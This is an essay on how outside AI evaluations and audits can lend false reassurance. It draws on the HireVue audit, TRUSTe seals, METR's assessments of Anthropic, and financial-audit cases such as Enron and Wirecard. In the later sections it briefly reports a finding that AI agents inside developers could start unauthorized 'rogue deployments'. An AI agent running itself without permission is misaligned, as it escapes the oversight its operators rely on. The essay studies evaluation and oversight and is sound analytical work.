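An evaluator that tests carefully and reports honestly can still make a deployment more dangerous if people assume its findings were more reassuring than they were. This kind of safety-washing can happen without anyone lying. For example, an evaluator might test part of a product, and the developer might truthfully mention the test. If customers and officials take this to mean that an expert found the product safe, customers might skip precautions they would otherwise have taken, and officials might see less need for stronger rules.

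A recent system card shows how narrow such a test can be. METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research and development. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the text for the system card. METR disclosed all this and called the assessment preliminary. But a hospital manager who hears only that METR evaluated the model may assume somebody checked how it handles patient records.

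Even people who know exactly what an evaluator tested can overestimate how safe a passing model is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models could help with a serious cyberattack, and that a test catches 60 of those 100 and never raises a false alarm. Then 940 models pass, and 40 of them (4.3%) are dangerous. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 4.3%, which is worthwhile, but a buyer would be wrong to think it rules out the danger. In practice, nobody knows how many dangerous models a test misses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

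### Greenwashing, ethics-washing and audit-washing

"Safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", a term environmentalists have used since the 1980s for companies advertising small green projects to distract from large harms. By the late 2010s, critics of technology companies were writing about *ethics-washing*, the use of ethical principles and advisory boards to hold off binding rules. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to guidelines from a European Commission expert group he had served on. He had helped draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, and he wrote that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase.

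The term *audit-washing* is closer to what worries evaluators. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu used it in a report for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, they warned that a poor audit can distract from the harms it should reduce, or even excuse them. They blamed the lack of common standards, since even outside auditors often judge a company against its own goals.

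Adam Scholl brought the term "safetywashing" into discussions of AI risk with a 2022 forum post. Some researchers have since used the term more narrowly, for general improvements in AI ability that people present as progress on safety. An evaluator's report can contribute to safetywashing in Scholl's broader sense even if it is entirely about safety.

### HireVue and its auditor

The best-documented case of a company overselling an outside audit of its AI comes from hiring. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the company's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. About a year later, on 12 January 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop analyzing applicants' faces (EPIC, 2021). The same day, HireVue released the results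 of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written those words, but its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) limits them to ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA stated that the audit was not comprehensive and did not cover the assessments HireVue builds for particular clients. HireVue also called the audited product "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a case that would raise difficult questions about fairness.

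ORCAA's audit was also less extensive than many people would expect. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and a fairness researcher. It then worked with HireVue to rank the interviewees' concerns and list possible remedies. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, though HireVue said it had not restricted access. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word about which remedies were in place.

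In HireVue's defence, it published the full report and mentioned early-career candidates in its press release. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the auditor's warning on this point. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran a firm that monitors AI systems, said that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing material was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

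ORCAA made the audit easier for HireVue to publicise. Its first finding was broad and favourable, and still read well without the limits set out two pages earlier. ORCAA ended by praising HireVue for volunteering, which it called evidence that the company cared about fairness. When The Markup asked O'Neil about the audit, she said she could not comment. HireVue could therefore keep describing the audit without public correction from the person whose reputation made it valuable.

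The audit may also have done some good. HireVue's software used to set aside very short answers for human review, and minority candidates gave such answers more often. HireVue changed this after an analysis that the audit prompted, and it reported completing three other steps since the audit, including making instructions clearer. Anyone who thinks ORCAA should have refused the job has to weigh the loss of these changes.

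There is no good evidence about how many people the press release misled. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring at the time, and nobody seems to have measured whether the audit changed that. The publicity did not prevent regulation either. New York City later required bias audits of automated hiring tools, and HireVue (2023) announced in January 2023 that it had hired another firm to audit its algorithms under that law. The HireVue case is therefore evidence that a company overstated a limited audit, but not that the overstatement changed what customers or lawmakers did.

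### When the seal is on the worse websites

A study of website seals gives better evidence on whether people are right to be reassured. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than others.

Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, began with a simple condition. A seal should raise a sensible person's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

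**P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)**

This condition can fail because dishonest sites have more to gain from a seal. If the certifier's checks are weak, dishonest sites apply more often than honest ones and still pass. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

To find out which sites were trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address, counted the messages that followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

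Edelman's sample contained about 515,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of them as bad, but it gave that rating to 5.4% of the 874 sites with a TRUSTe seal, according to the technology columnist Brian Livingston. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also answered Edelman's four examples of bad certified sites. It said that two were no longer in its program and that it would require a third to submit its software for review. The fourth, it said, had never had a seal and was on the public member list because of a database error. That reply weakens one of Edelman's examples, but the inaccurate list is itself a reason to doubt the certifier. A fairer objection is that Edelman measured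 spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman thought users did not know those rules and took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, a mistake that readers of a system card can also make.

The Better Business Bureau's BBBOnline privacy seal did better than TRUSTe's. It was on 284 of the sites, and three of them (1.1%) were bad. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?* reports that Edelman attributed this to the bureau's detailed checks on applicants. The bureau also charged the sites it certified, so payment alone cannot explain TRUSTe's result. The strictness of the checks seems to have mattered more, though three bad sites is a small number to draw conclusions from.

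TRUSTe rarely punished its members. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certifications in ten years. He asks why people didn't learn to ignore such a seal, and suggests that some learn slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, so its seal may have earned a good reputation that worse companies later exploited.

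Those founders had wanted private certification instead of the privacy rules that the FTC was threatening to impose. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. This is stronger evidence than the HireVue case that voluntary checks can replace law, although the FTC might have chosen not to regulate even without the seals.

Edelman's condition also applies to an evaluator's name in a system card. If a developer names its evaluator with every major model, whatever the tests find, safe and unsafe models are equally likely to carry the name, so readers can learn about a model's safety only from the findings. If the developer names the evaluator only after good results, readers can learn something from the name, but they need to know how often the developer left it out.

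### Do audits and labels raise trust in AI?

Whether an audit reassures people is a separate question from whether it should. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through their bank. One group read about an automated adviser with no quality check. Another read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. A control group had a certified human adviser. Participants decided how much to invest and rated their trust, then learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed.

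News of success or failure affected trust much more than certification or proof, which had almost no effect. The median investment was higher with the mathematically verified adviser, at €65,000 compared with €50,000, but there was no reliable effect on investment, so the gap may be due to chance. The money was also imaginary, which seriously limits what the study can show about how people take risks.

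Tausch and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Two, including a 2024 study of AI certification labels, found that labels had no effect on trust, but a 2016 study of shopping sites found that seals increased it. In survey data from 2020, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said certifications were very important when they looked for a financial adviser. People may sincerely say this and still ignore a label when they choose. A label may also add nothing once a product already seems trustworthy enough. If so, an outside evaluation would increase trust in an unknown developer more than in a famous one.

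*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, found that interviewees liked the idea of an unbiased third party issuing the labels but disagreed about whether labels would create trust. Some were sceptical of AI regardless of the label. Interviews like these can show why people might trust a label, but they can't measure how much more of a product people would buy because of it.

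No published experiment seems to cover the case that matters most here, in which a developer of advanced AI names an outside evaluator at a launch. None of the studies above tested the people who would rely on that name, such as hospital buyers, legislators' staff and company directors. A useful experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give buyers the same system card with and without the evaluator's paragraph, and ask what they think the evaluator checked, what precautions they would take and whether they would buy. Until someone does this, nobody can say with confidence how much false reassurance evaluators cause.

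### The case against taking part

Some critics think evaluators should stop even without such measurements. Gabriel Alfour co-founded the AI company Conjecture and, as Clearer Thinking notes, advises the campaign group ControlAI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026), he complained that AI policy groups care too much about respectability to tell the public plainly about the risk of extinction. He argued in a later essay that evaluators' work is harmful and that funders should consider ending it.

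Alfour's first objection is that evaluations matter only if binding rules force developers to act on them. Apollo Research's plans assumed such rules, and Alfour replied that none existed. He knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained. He also thought evaluators were drawing money and attention away from the campaign for the rules they needed.

That objection is now too strong as a claim about the law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, and its accompanying code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the gravest risks. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI that deal mainly with safety plans, disclosure and incident reports. But Alfour is still largely right about the United States, where an evaluator's bad result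 does not alone oblige a developer to hold back a model. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't refute him, because it followed the company's own tests.

The claim about lost attention is harder to judge. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations have succeeded politically partly because they seem scientifically neutral and burden industry lightly, so they offend few people. A politician might plausibly support them instead of something stricter. Abdu and Jacobs add in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build AI also help design and market evaluations, which gives them more power over policy. Neither point shows that stricter rules would have passed if evaluators had stayed away. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon.

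Defenders of evaluators reply that lawmakers need tests before they can require them. It is easier for a legislature to require an existing test than to create a new authority and hope it invents one. Evaluators also produce evidence that campaigners can use, though the campaigner Holly Elmore doubts that it persuades anyone. *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?* reproduces an exchange in which she says that people once expected results to shock lawmakers into action, but that no scientific finding will replace advocacy. Jim Babcock answers that experts also need the results to understand what is happening. They could both be right, since a finding that is useless in a campaign can still help an official draft a rule.

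### Who has to prove what

Alfour also objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong people. He argues that if leading experts think a technology might kill everyone, its developers should have to prove that it will not. Evaluators instead assume that a developer may go ahead until somebody demonstrates a danger. *Shifting the burden of proof* had made the same complaint earlier, warning of a norm of assuming a model is safe when the evaluation team finds nothing.

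This is the strongest objection, because tests miss things. Under a rule of "deploy unless an outsider finds a danger", every weakness in the testing helps the developer. A short access period, a broken tool and an overlooked test all make a clean result more likely. If the developer had to prove safety, the same weaknesses would count against it, and it would have a reason to give evaluators more time.

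The usual reply is that evaluators did not create this default. In most countries companies may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so people who want a restriction already have to argue for it. Until 1938, American drugmakers could sell a medicine without showing that it was safe, and until 1962 they could do so without showing that it worked. Both changes followed drug disasters, and evidence of harm helped bring them about. An evaluator that documents dangers today may therefore help shift the burden of proof to companies later.

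That reply defends evaluators who find dangers better than it defends those who report finding none. An evaluator can, however, require the developer to write down its argument that the model is safe, and then judge that argument instead of looking for dangers. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so gaps in the evidence count against it. METR did something close to this with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could deploy regardless, so it bore the burden of proof only within the review.

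### The comparison with bank supervisors

Alfour's remaining objection is that evaluators present themselves as independent although they rely on developers for access and share their social world, so people take their silence as a sign that nothing is urgent. A developer can strengthen that impression by the comparisons it chooses. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He wrote that this "has precedent in the banking industry", where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

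In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that METR was not a meaningful check. Gyges pointed out that Anthropic can send METR away, while a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR had about 35 employees, few of them working directly on evaluations, to watch a company with thousands. Gyges called the plan a "fig leaf" and the comparison to bank supervision a malicious lie, and accused METR of complicity for not correcting it.

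The criticism of the comparison between METR and bank supervisors is fair. Supervisors have the kind of access that Amodei described, but they also have legal powers, and those powers are what make people feel safe about banks. (Contrary to what Gyges suggests, supervisors do not send bankers to prison, but they can issue binding orders and refer crimes to prosecutors.) A reader who knows little about METR could easily conclude that it can order Anthropic to stop. The charge of lying goes too far, since Amodei named METR's tasks and did not claim that it could give orders. METR still had reason to correct the comparison, as it had in 2024 with a similar misreading of its role.

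The staffing objection depends on the task. Thirty-five people cannot watch everything Anthropic does, but a few can check one important claim, as METR did that autumn. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

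Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's wording. This is the best recent evidence for taking part, because METR made Anthropic's account less reassuring. But readers still had to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to say that there were redactions, so readers at least knew what kind of information was missing.

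If METR had refused to take part, the public would also have missed a more worrying finding. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more private information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, in which agents run without permission, though not to make them hard to shut down. An outsider with access only to public products could not have established this. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations give some information, especially to people who understand what the evaluators measured, but launch announcements also reach many people who don't understand this.

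### A break-even example

An evaluator deciding whether to take part can compare the harm its work prevents with the harm its name might add. Suppose customers will use a product a million times and one use in 10,000 causes a serious harm, so the expected total is 100 harms. The developer fixes some of the faults the evaluator finds, which reduces the expected harm per use by 10%. If the number of uses stays the same, the expected total falls to 90.

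Now suppose that the evaluator's name also persuades people to use the product more. At 1,111,000 uses, the total is back to about 100. An increase of roughly 11% has cancelled the benefit. In general, if an evaluation cuts harm per use by a fraction *r* and raises use by a fraction *g*, total harm stays the same when:

**(1 + g) × (1 − r) = 1, so g = r / (1 − r)**

| Cut in harm per use | Rise in use that cancels it |
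|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 100% |

An evaluation that barely makes the product safer can therefore do net harm even if its endorsement effect is small. If it halves the danger, it does net harm only when use more than doubles. If the gap in investment that Tausch and colleagues saw were real and applied to AI products, use would rise by 30%, and an evaluation would have to cut harm per use by about 23% to offset the rise. If their finding on trust is the better guide, use would hardly rise. We can't tell from current evidence which is closer to the truth.

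Some factors left out of the example favour taking part. More use brings more benefits as well as more harm. Some new customers would otherwise have used a rival product. If the rival causes one harm in 10,000 uses and the evaluated product now causes 0.9 in 10,000, every customer who switches reduces the total harm, so growth from switching can't cancel the benefit. Some of the worst harms also don't depend on the number of customers. If agents could start a rogue deployment inside a developer, a 10% cut in that risk is worth having however many users the product has.

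The calculation also omits effects that could increase harm. Reassured customers may drop their own precautions or connect the product to more sensitive data. If this raises harm per use by 5%, an increase in use of only about 6% cancels the original benefit.

The effect on legislation could be larger than any of these. Suppose a proposed law would halve the harm and has a 40% chance of passing if no evaluator takes part. Expected harm is then 80% of what it would be with no law. If an evaluator takes part and cuts harm by 10%, with or without the law, that benefit is cancelled if its participation also lowers the law's chances from 40% to about 22%. One evaluation seems unlikely to cause a fall that large, but it is more plausible for a whole industry of voluntary auditors that a government can point to as an alternative to the law. If evaluators' findings make the law more likely to pass,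 as their defenders expect, the same calculation favours taking part.

### When to accept and when to refuse

These calculations give an evaluator a reason to take part when somebody is likely to act on its findings. The evaluator can ask what the developer changed after the last outside evaluation. If the developer cannot name a single repair or delay, there is little reason to expect even a 10% cut in harm. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) similarly says that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing has meaningful consequences. Where the law imposes none, customers can still penalize the developer by refusing to buy, but only if they learn of the failure.

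Bad results must therefore be as easy to make public as good ones. If the developer can publish praise and withhold criticism, the evaluator's name will appear on safe and unsafe products alike, or mostly on those whose reputations needed improving. An evaluator should refuse to lend its name on those terms, however good its tests are.

An evaluator also needs to be free and willing to correct the developer. ORCAA clearly stated the limits of its audit, but most people read HireVue's press release. An evaluator can make its finding harder to misuse by stating the limit in the same sentence. For example, "in ten days of testing we did not find that the model could do X, and we did not test Y" is much harder to turn into an advertisement than "works as advertised". If the developer removes the second half, the evaluator should publish the full sentence under its own name.

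The case for taking part also depends on the product. It is stronger when an evaluator examines dangers inside a developer, where its endorsement has little effect on how many people are exposed. An evaluator should be more careful with a consumer product from a little-known company, because the evaluator's name may be the main reason people try it.

An evaluator that expects its tests to lead to repairs, but does not trust the developer to describe them fairly, can offer to test on condition that the developer never mentions the tests. This removes the endorsement and keeps the repairs, but customers and lawmakers learn nothing from the tests. Such secrecy is reasonable if the developer is willing to fix a fault before launch, but if the developer plans to leave a danger in place, secrecy protects the developer and leaves customers exposed to it.

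## How financial auditors are held responsible without running the company

Financial auditors have long worked under a similar limit. They check a company's annual accounts, which report what it earned, owns and owes, but its managers run the business. An auditor cannot stop a reckless takeover and is not expected to. If the company collapses, investors and regulators will still want to know why the auditor signed off on the accounts.

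### The four kinds of audit opinion

An audit opinion is the auditor's signed conclusion about the accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 3101* covers the clean opinion, and PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the three alternatives:

- A *clean* opinion (formally "unqualified") states that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects, meaning that they contain no error big enough to matter to readers.
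- A *qualified* opinion states that the picture is fair except for a problem that the auditor describes.
- An *adverse* opinion states that the picture is not fair.
- In a *disclaimer*, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually because it could not get enough evidence.

The PCAOB also regulates the wording of audit opinions. A qualified opinion should contain the word "except" or "exception", because the board considers "subject to" too weak. The auditor must describe the limits of its work in its own report, not leave them to a note in the client's accounts. If the client significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion. Under that rule, METR could not have given a clean opinion on the GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in 2023, however good its test results, because it never had access to that version.

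Under an older standard in the PCAOB's archive, an auditor whose name appears on a company's accounts should make clear in its report what work it did and how much responsibility it accepts. AI evaluators could immediately adopt the same rule for system cards that name them.

### Why companies need a clean opinion

A listed American company must file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a disclaimer or an adverse opinion does not satisfy the rules, and a qualified opinion is acceptable only in rare cases, with an advance waiver. If the auditor qualifies its opinion because it could not do all the necessary work, SEC staff treat the required audit as not done. The annual report then counts as late, and the company may lose access to simplified forms for selling new shares and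 for paying employees in shares.

Lenders add to the pressure, since many loan agreements require borrowers to deliver accounts with a clean audit opinion each year, and those that don't may have to repay the loan early. Stock exchanges can also threaten to delist a company, as Nasdaq did in 2005 with the supercomputer maker Cray after Cray's auditor disclaimed an opinion on its internal financial controls, though Compliance Week lists a later notice in which Nasdaq confirmed that Cray met its requirements.

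Auditors rarely have to publish an adverse opinion on a listed company's accounts, because they tell the managers which figure they cannot accept and the managers usually correct it. But auditors cannot veto business decisions. A company that makes a terrible investment and reports the loss accurately is entitled to a clean opinion.

### What a US auditor must do about an illegal act

An auditor that finds lawbreaking has duties beyond its opinion. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* contains the current text. It applies when an auditor learns of a possible illegal act during an audit, even one too small to affect the accounts:

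1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and what it could do to the accounts, counting possible fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, knows about it.
3. The auditor reports to the whole board if three conditions hold: the act materially affects the accounts, neither management nor the board has put things right in good time, and the auditor expects this failure to justify resigning or departing from a standard opinion.
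4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. It may resign instead of staying on, but it must send the report either way.

The last step prevents an auditor from leaving quietly. The SEC can fine an auditor that willfully skips it, and private parties can't sue the auditor over what the report contains. So the auditor has a reason to report and some protection when it does, but it still can't stop the illegal act.

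Auditors sent the SEC only about 30 of these reports between 1996 and early 2003. It is unclear from the number alone whether boards usually fix the problem once an auditor raises it or auditors avoid reaching the conclusions that trigger a report.

When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company has four business days to file a public notice that states which happened and describes any recent disagreements with the auditor. The company must also ask the former auditor to state in a letter whether that account is correct, and must file the letter.

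Super Micro, a maker of computer servers, had to file such a notice in October 2024. Its auditor, EY, had resigned because it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The shares lost about a third of their value that day. A board committee later reported finding no evidence of management misconduct, and a new auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion. Auditors therefore have good reason not to threaten a public resignation lightly, since it can be very costly to a company whose accounts turn out to be acceptable.

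### How suspicious an auditor has to be

In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, English judges considered whether auditors were liable for missing false stock figures. The mill's manager had exaggerated its stocks of cotton and yarn for years to make a failing business look profitable, and the auditors had accepted his signed certificates. They could have caught him by comparing the stock figures with the mill's purchases and sales, but they did not try. Lord Justice Lopes said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the Court of Appeal held that the auditors were not liable, because an auditor may trust an apparently honest company official unless something arouses suspicion.

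An auditor that relied on a manager's certificate today would fail the profession's standards. In 1938 investigators discovered that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented millions of dollars' worth of inventory and customer debts. The profession then began to require auditors to watch inventory being counted and to write directly to customers who supposedly owed money. Section 10A also requires every audit to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts.

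Much AI evaluation is closer to auditing as it was practiced in 1896, when auditors could rely on what managers told them unless they had cause for doubt. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and said so. That was reasonable if METR had no cause for doubt and claimed no more than the evidence supported. But auditors stopped giving clean opinions on that basis after they learned how easily managers could invent the evidence.

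### Who may rely on an opinion

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court had to decide whether a careless auditor must compensate the people who read its opinion, who may be thousands of strangers. The auditors had certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1 million, and had given it 32 signed copies of the certification to show to lenders and others. The company was insolvent, and its books included more than $700,000 in fictitious customer debts. Ultramares, which had lent the company money, sued the auditors.

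Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared that auditors would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a fraud claim to go to trial. An auditor that states something as fact without genuine belief in it can commit fraud, even if it never meant to help the company cheat. A jury may treat extreme carelessness as evidence that the auditor lacked that belief.

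In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that the auditors of the electronics company Fidelity owed no duty of care to Caparo as an investor. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken it over. Fidelity's accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The Lords reasoned that the law required the audit so that shareholders as a group could supervise the directors, not to help someone decide whether to buy shares.

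These rulings limit who can collect damages. Cardozo's reason was that the damages could be ruinous, but a careless auditor may still have wronged the lenders. The *Caparo* test is more useful for moral judgments. An evaluator that writes a private memo for a developer's engineers has not invited a hospital to rely on it. If the evaluator approves a paragraph for a public system card, it knows that customers will read it and should say what they can and cannot use it for.

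### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its managers had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that Enron treated as separate businesses. The chief financial officer ran some of these partnerships. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had given Enron clean opinions year after year. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

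Andersen knew a good deal about the risks. In February 2001 its partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. An internal email about the meeting recorded their concern about Enron's aggressive deals, and that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

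Enron also misled its auditor. Enron could keep a partnership called Chewco out of its accounts only if outsiders put up at least 3% of the partnership's capital at their own risk. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden a side agreement under which about half of that money was not really at risk. When Andersen learned of the agreement in November 2001, it warned Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts, as Section 10A requires. By then, Enron was a month from bankruptcy, and it had to cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

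The government prosecuted Andersen because the firm's staff had shredded large quantities of Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. Its clients still needed an auditor to sign their accounts, and the SEC wrote a special rule for those that could no longer get a proper report from Andersen. In 2005, when few of the firm's 85,000 employees worldwide still worked for it, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told jurors that they must find that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong.

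In a separate case over the clean opinions, the SEC settled in 2008 with David Duncan, the Andersen partner who had led the Enron audit. The SEC alleged that he had been reckless in not knowing the opinions were false. He agreed to a permanent ban from practicing before the commission, without admitting or denying the allegation. Andersen paid Enron's investors $72.5 million, about 1% of the $7.2 billion they recovered. Most of the rest came from banks that had helped finance Enron's deals. These proportions are a poor measure of blame, since the banks could pay far more than Andersen, which had almost no money left.

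### EY and Wirecard

EY could have uncovered the fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company, with a much simpler check. Wirecard said that trustees in Asia held its money in bank accounts there. In June 2020 its board announced that about €1.9 billion in such accounts was "highly unlikely" to exist, and the company filed for insolvency within days (Degen 2026). EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for years and refused one only for the 2019 accounts.

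The *Financial Times* reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and its trustee as evidence of a supposed balance of up to €1 billion at a Singapore bank, without asking the bank directly. An auditor who later investigated EY's work could not understand how it had given Wirecard's 2016 accounts a clean opinion on the evidence he reviewed, and he suspected "serious failings", according to a court judgment reprinted in WPK Magazin (2026).

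EY has defended itself by pointing to an elaborate fraud with false documents. It also helped to expose the fraud in 2020, when two Philippine banks told it that the papers recording Wirecard's money were fake. But its role in the exposure makes the earlier omission look worse, because Wirecard collapsed about a week after EY asked the banks and refused to sign. Doing the same a few years earlier might have saved later lenders and shareholders a great deal of money.

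In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. It also fined five individual auditors. The courts have taken longer and so far have ruled mostly on procedure.

Thousands of shareholders wanted to pursue EY, Wirecard's auditor, through a collective test case. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court (BayObLG) refused because the law allowed such cases only over false information given to the market. Knauth (2026) explains in *Bundesgerichtshof* that, in the judges' view, Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the false accounts, with EY's opinion attached. According to the official text, the BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), it makes no difference whether shareholders accuse EY of its own wrong or of assisting Wirecard's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the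 ruling in 2026.

Neither court cleared EY, and shareholders can still sue it individually for breaching its duties as an auditor. Their lawyers plan to resume suits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Under a new version of the law, test cases can expressly cover audit opinions, according to Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026), but the change came too late for Wirecard's shareholders. In February 2026, the Federal Court also allowed a bank that had lent to Wirecard to pursue its own suit against EY without waiting for the test case.

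The largest single claim against EY comes from Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who is seeking €1.5 billion, according to heise's *Wirecard scandal*. In December 2025 the Federal Court ordered EY to give him access to its audit files. German law at the time of the audits capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €4 million per audit of a listed company. The files could be decisive because he has to prove that EY acted intentionally to recover far more than that.

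Shareholders have little hope of recovering their money from Wirecard itself. Deloitte Legal puts their claims at about €8.5 billion and those of other creditors at about €7 billion, against available assets of roughly €650 million. In November 2025 the Federal Court ruled that shareholders cannot share in those assets alongside ordinary creditors, which gives them more reason to pursue EY. The courts have not yet decided how much EY owes, if anything.

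Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Everyone at the trial accepts that people at Wirecard committed a fraud worth billions, but they disagree about who those people were. The judges plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Wirecard* (2026).

### Blame for the fraud and blame for the assurance

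The Munich judges have to decide who committed the fraud, while the courts hearing the suits against EY have to decide whether it wrongly told people that the accounts were sound. Even if the judges convict all three defendants, that will not change EY's responsibility for its opinions.

An auditor and a company's managers can be to blame for losses of different sizes. Suppose the managers steal €100 million in January. In March an auditor carelessly gives the accounts a clean opinion, and in April a bank relies on that opinion to lend the company €50 million, which the company never repays. The auditor's carelessness contributed to the bank's loss, but not to the loss of the €100 million, which was stolen before the auditor gave the opinion. If the managers steal another €20 million in the summer, and an honest opinion would have led the directors to dismiss them, the auditor shares responsibility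 for that loss too.

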